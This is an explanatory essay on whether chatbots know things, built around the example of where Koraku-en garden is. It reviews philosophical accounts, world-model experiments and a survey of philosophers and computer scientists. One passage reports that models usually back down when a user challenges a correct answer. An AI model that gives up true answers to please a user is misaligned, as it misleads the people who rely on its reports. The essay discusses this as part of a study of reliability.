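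People also build simulators from what they know, so a model that tests its ideas in one can't discover what the builders left out. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a company that tested warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, which greatly affected how well the software performed. Another company's robot could walk on almost every floor until it met an unusually rough carpet, and its engineers then bought more carpets. Checking against a simulator has the same weakness as checking one book against another, although a good simulator can test many conclusions that no book states.

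### What a failed test changes

Suppose the spaceship reader gets 700 of 1,000 inferences about forests right, and a forester then corrects one of the mistakes. If the reader learns only that answer, the score rises to 701. If the reader also realises from the correction that film-makers cut the hours when nothing happens, the reader might correct fifty other answers too.

Language models can also gain either way. When Lean rejects a step in a proof, a model can try another, and when a protein fails to bind, the laboratory can discard it. Neither result changes the model's parameters unless developers use it for further training. If they don't, and nobody includes the result in the next prompt, the model may make the same mistake again. The saved instructions in the humanoid test partly solve this problem. A model that writes down how to lift a box can do better next time without changing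 its parameters, but it loses the benefit if someone deletes the file. The Go network's parameters, by contrast, changed as it played, so what it learned from one game could affect its moves in positions it had never encountered.

Young doubts that further training brings models much closer to the world, since human feedback reflects what people think the world is like. That criticism is fair for ratings, but not for training that uses a proof checker or measurements of binding. Such training still improves a model only on what the test covers, as shown by the orbit model, which had not learned gravity. In a separate part of the humanoid test, researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once. Training in a simulator could teach a model to grip more gently, but only if the simulated dishes can break.

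## Whether a chatbot knows where a garden is

Koraku-en is a large landscape garden in Okayama, a city in western Japan. If someone asks a chatbot where the garden is and it answers "Okayama", the answer is right, but philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot knows it. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale University, discussed this example in The Journal of Neuroscience in January 2026. She thinks a chatbot could have what she calls instrumental knowledge of where the garden is. Her account has three conditions, which resemble the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief:

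- Truth: the garden has to be in Okayama, and it is.
- Instrumental belief: the chatbot needs an internal state that guides the successful use of an instrument. Here the instrument is next-word prediction, and the state is whatever makes "Okayama" much more probable than "Kyoto" after "Koraku-en is in".
- Justification: the answer has to come from a process that reliably produces true answers. The chatbot doesn't need to be able to say where it got the answer.

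Paul had presented an earlier form of the idea in *What Does a Large Language Model Know?* (2024), a lecture to neuroscientists in Chicago.

The belief condition is easy to meet, because a model can predict text well even when what it predicts is false. If every guidebook wrongly put the garden in Kyoto, a state that favoured "Kyoto" would help the model predict text just as well. So whether a true answer counts as knowledge depends mostly on reliability, and Paul doubts that current models are reliable enough.

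How reliable language models are depends on how exact the answer has to be. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, has three articles on the same garden. *Koraku-en*, *Korakuen Garden* and *Kōraku-en* all place it in Okayama. One dates it to 1700 and the other two to 1687, a small disagreement, since work began in 1687 and finished in 1700. But two of the articles give coordinates about 1.25 kilometres apart. The garden covers 13 hectares and would be only about 365 metres across if it were square, so at least one pair of coordinates must be outside it.

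Three articles are a tiny sample, but they show how a model could be reliable about which city a garden is in but not about where in the city it is. Paul's doubt seems too strong about which cities famous gardens are in, but reasonable about obscure subjects, such as the countries where rare fungi grow. The models Uryu tested mostly got those countries wrong.

### Whether the model has a map

Paul and Ilker Yildirim, a psychologist at Yale, contrast instrumental knowledge with worldly knowledge, which relies on a model of the world. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) defines a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world, including what causes what. For example, people can imagine how objects would roll or tip, and so work out that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. Yildirim and Paul think a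 program might translate well between two languages with very little worldly knowledge, by learning how words and phrases in one language correspond to those in the other.

Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it was easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the same wrong answer eight times out of ten. Someone who imagined the objects would have noticed that the problem was the same. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. One pair of questions to a model from 2023 is weak evidence, but the method is useful because it changes the words without changing the situation.

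A world model of the garden would be something like a map. In 2023, Yildirim and Paul left open whether language models have world models, and expected most of what the models learn to include only limited or partial worldly knowledge. They reasoned that detailed world models require a lot of resources, so training would favour only as much detail as common tasks require. In the 2026 article, Paul assumes that language models lack world models.

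That assumption now seems too strong. Gurnee and Tegmark could estimate the positions of places around the world from the internal numbers of a model trained on text, though their estimates were much less accurate within New York City. LLMpedia's articles similarly agree on the city but not on the location within it. We would expect this if training favours only useful detail, because people who write about Koraku-en usually mention Okayama but seldom need the garden's exact position.

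Experiments with the board game Othello provide better evidence that a model uses such information. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on random legal games and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. But Othello has only 64 squares, each with its own symbol, and the model had more than a million training examples. Yildirim and Paul doubt that ordinary text covers the world so thoroughly or divides it so neatly. Vafa and colleagues also found that a model of this kind could confuse boards that allow the same moves.

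Paul's account doesn't depend on the assumption, because a chatbot can meet her three conditions with or without a map. If it uses a map, some of its knowledge is also worldly. The answer "Okayama" doesn't show whether it uses one, since a model could produce that answer just by associating the names "Koraku-en" and "Okayama". A better question is whether a straight line from Koraku-en to Kenroku-en, a garden in Kanazawa, passes north or south of Kyoto. It passes well to the north, and this probably isn't written in any book. A model might calculate the answer from memorized coordinates, but coordinates preserve the arrangement of places just as a map does. An examiner would have to ask about many such lines, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

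### Tools, textbooks and people

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul, deny that language models have knowledge of any kind. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. On this view, a tourist may learn where Koraku-en is by asking a chatbot, even though the chatbot doesn't know where it is.

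They also argue that prediction can't provide an understanding of causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light repeat in sequence on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that there is a traffic light outside. In their view, people learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference it makes. This objection is weaker now that models run code and control robots, and it matters little to whether a chatbot knows where a garden is, since a person can know that without knowing much about causes. The comparison with tools isn't conclusive either. A computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, but a computer model of a chess player does play chess, so Goddu and colleagues would need to show that knowing is more like being wet than like playing chess.

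Others argue that a chatbot doesn't even answer the question about the garden, because it only predicts which words are likely to come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. The goal of a model's training doesn't fully describe what the trained model does, and developers also train chatbots for other goals, such as following instructions. None of this shows that a chatbot knows anything. Millière and Buckner think researchers must study trained models to learn what they can do, and that a correct answer may come from a shallow pattern. Their point also suggests that Paul describes the instrument too narrowly. For a chatbot, the instrument might be answering questions rather than predicting words.

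Young, in *Large Language Epistemology*, compares a language model with two familiar sources of information. People trust a textbook because they trust its authors, although nobody would say that the book knows anything. They trust a person who knows the subject. A model isn't quite like a textbook, because it combines a huge range of sources and no particular authors are responsible for the result. In that respect it is more like a person, but a person can't know something without believing it, and Young doubts that models have substantial beliefs, since they usually back down when a user challenges them.

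Young's conclusion is closer to the textbook's. He expects models to be most reliable on facts that don't depend on context, such as the location of a garden. A visitor can use a guidebook to Okayama to find Koraku-en, even though the guidebook doesn't know where the garden is.

Models don't always back down. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when users state a belief based on a false claim, models often correct the claim and fail to acknowledge the belief. Correcting a user isn't quite the same as defending an earlier answer, though. Suppose a chatbot gives the right city for 95 gardens out of 100, and a user objects to every answer. If the chatbot replaces all 100, at most five of its final answers will be right. Reports of a chatbot's reliability should therefore say whether users argued with it. But giving up "Okayama" doesn't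 clearly show that a chatbot never believed it, because people sometimes give up true beliefs under pressure too.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging a model's answers as claims to knowledge without deciding whether the model knows anything. The standard is whether the model has good enough grounds for the confidence it expresses. A chatbot has such grounds for saying that Paris is the capital of France, but not for saying that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday if it can't see the tracking data. By the same standard, a chatbot without web access could confidently say that Koraku-en is in Okayama, but not that the garden is open this afternoon. This is practical advice for users, and people could accept it whether or not they think models know things.

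### Libraries and invented names

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. In her view, they pass on what people have found out and don't have beliefs or goals of their own. The chatbot's answer about Koraku-en would then pass on something written down by people who knew the garden.

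Chatbots write sentences that nobody has written before, which a printing press doesn't do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend Gopnik's view against this objection. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare even if the machine made it by accident, because the biographer's words were about him. They then imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is new and false, but it still gets a meaning from the human writing that the program used. A program that drew single words at random would produce a sentence only by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think such a string would have no meaning as a whole.

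They think language models are more like the program that swaps names. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So a chatbot that wrongly put Koraku-en in Kyoto would still have written a meaningful sentence about the garden.

This defence explains how a new sentence can have meaning, but not how it can pass on knowledge if the chatbot drew it from two books whose authors didn't know the conclusion.

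Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem of their own. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The description fits Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have got its reference from earlier uses. In a harder version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe it.

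A defender of Gopnik's view could say that the names still refer because of human intentions, whether those of the model's trainers, its creators, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with all four options, though they think the reader is the most promising. They find it simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should treat these cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, though they don't claim that it is true. They assumed that models could do the harder task and left it to others to establish how reliably models do it.

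A similar test would work for gardens. Someone could ask a chatbot to draw an imaginary garden in typed characters, make up a name for its pond and say which side of the teahouse the pond is on. Anyone could check the answer against the drawing. If the chatbot repeatedly got such questions right, it couldn't be passing on an author's knowledge of the pond, because the pond isn't in any book. Gopnik's view therefore explains the answer about Okayama much better than it would answers about the pond. Paul could treat both the same way, by asking how reliable the chatbot is at each kind of question.

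### Knowledge without contact

Most people who know where the garden Koraku-en is have never been to Okayama, and neither has a chatbot. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that knowing about something doesn't require direct contact with it. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that any knowledge used in a successful inference is evidence, even if it was itself inferred. In Bird's view, Tycho Brahe's observations were evidence for Kepler's conclusion that planets move in ellipses, and that conclusion was in turn evidence for Newton's law of force. Bird also points out that he remembers the melting point of lead, 327.5°C, but doesn't remember learning it.

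Gomes and Shyam apply this to Bender and Koller's octopus, which knows about life on land only from messages on a cable. They ask how its position differs from that of scientists who study viruses or quarks, which nobody can perceive with unaided senses. One difference is that scientists can do things to viruses and see how their instruments respond, while the octopus can at first only listen. So the comparison shows that contact doesn't have to come through the senses, but it doesn't show that people could have learned about viruses without testing anything. Being unable to test things matters less for Koraku-en, because many of the people who wrote about it had been there.

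Gomes and Shyam also argue that the output of some AI systems must be knowledge because people have built further knowledge on it, for example about Go and protein folding. This doesn't follow. A doctor can learn from a thermometer that a patient has a fever, but the thermometer doesn't know this. Bird's principle that only known premises can lead to new knowledge is also open to question. Newton arrived at the law of force from the premise that the planets move in ellipses, which isn't exactly true because they pull on one another.

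Gomes and Shyam accept a modest definition of belief, under which a model believes something if it keeps giving the same answer to the same question. By this standard, a model that wrote LLMpedia's three articles would seem to believe that Koraku-en is in Okayama, but to have no settled belief about its coordinates. Gomes and Shyam limit their argument to knowledge that people can state in sentences, and accept that a language model doesn't know how to ride a bicycle.

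The table applies these views to three chatbots, all of which first answer "Okayama".

| View | Right about nearly all gardens | Right about this garden, wrong about most | Gives up the right answer when a user objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Knows, if it is reliable enough | Doesn't know | Unclear |
| Gomes and Shyam | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, if belief requires consistent answers |
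| Textbook or library | Doesn't know, but people can learn from it | Doesn't know, and people shouldn't rely on it | Doesn't know, but its first answer may be worth having |
| Goddu and colleagues | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |

On all of these views, a tourist can rely on the first chatbot and has reason to check the second one's answer. The views disagree about whether the chatbot knows anything, but that matters little to a tourist who only wants to find the garden.

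### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people for *Defining Knowledge*. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with five definitions of knowledge from 1 to 5. The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

| To know something is to have | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
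|---|---|---|
| A true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| A true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that can't be defined through belief or justification | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| A belief reached through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

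Respondents were also asked whether language models know things now, and whether they could in theory. The rest were undecided or found the question unclear.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Few people in either group thought that only humans can know things, but the question didn't rule out animals, so they may have been thinking of animals rather than computers. The survey included only about 38 computer scientists, so the gap between 34% and 31% amounts to about one person. The researchers recruited volunteers, mainly through mailing lists, and the respondents were judging models from 2024 or earlier.

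Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models partly because they define knowledge differently. Computer scientists were more willing to accept that a true belief is enough for knowledge, which would make it easier for a model to know things. But the two groups agreed to about the same extent with the definition based on virtue, which is probably the hardest for a model to meet. The paper doesn't report whether the people who accepted the looser definitions were the same people who said that models know things, so this explanation is untested.

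Fierro and colleagues also showed that whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. When they asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 about platypuses, it answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The researchers' version of the true-belief definition requires a model to accept whatever follows from a belief and nothing that conflicts with it, so the model didn't know by that definition that platypuses are mammals. It did know by the definition that requires justification, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also knew by the definition based on prediction, because mammals that lay eggs are rare.

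The first of these tests is very strict. Many people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't, and few would conclude from this that they don't know what a platypus is. The test of justification may be too lenient, since a model can give a good explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

The same tests would work for Koraku-en, with some care over names. A chatbot that puts the garden in Okayama should also say that it is in Japan and not in Tokyo. But another famous garden, Koishikawa Korakuen, is next to the Tokyo Dome stadium, so a chatbot hasn't contradicted itself if it says that Korakuen is in Tokyo when asked about gardens near the stadium.
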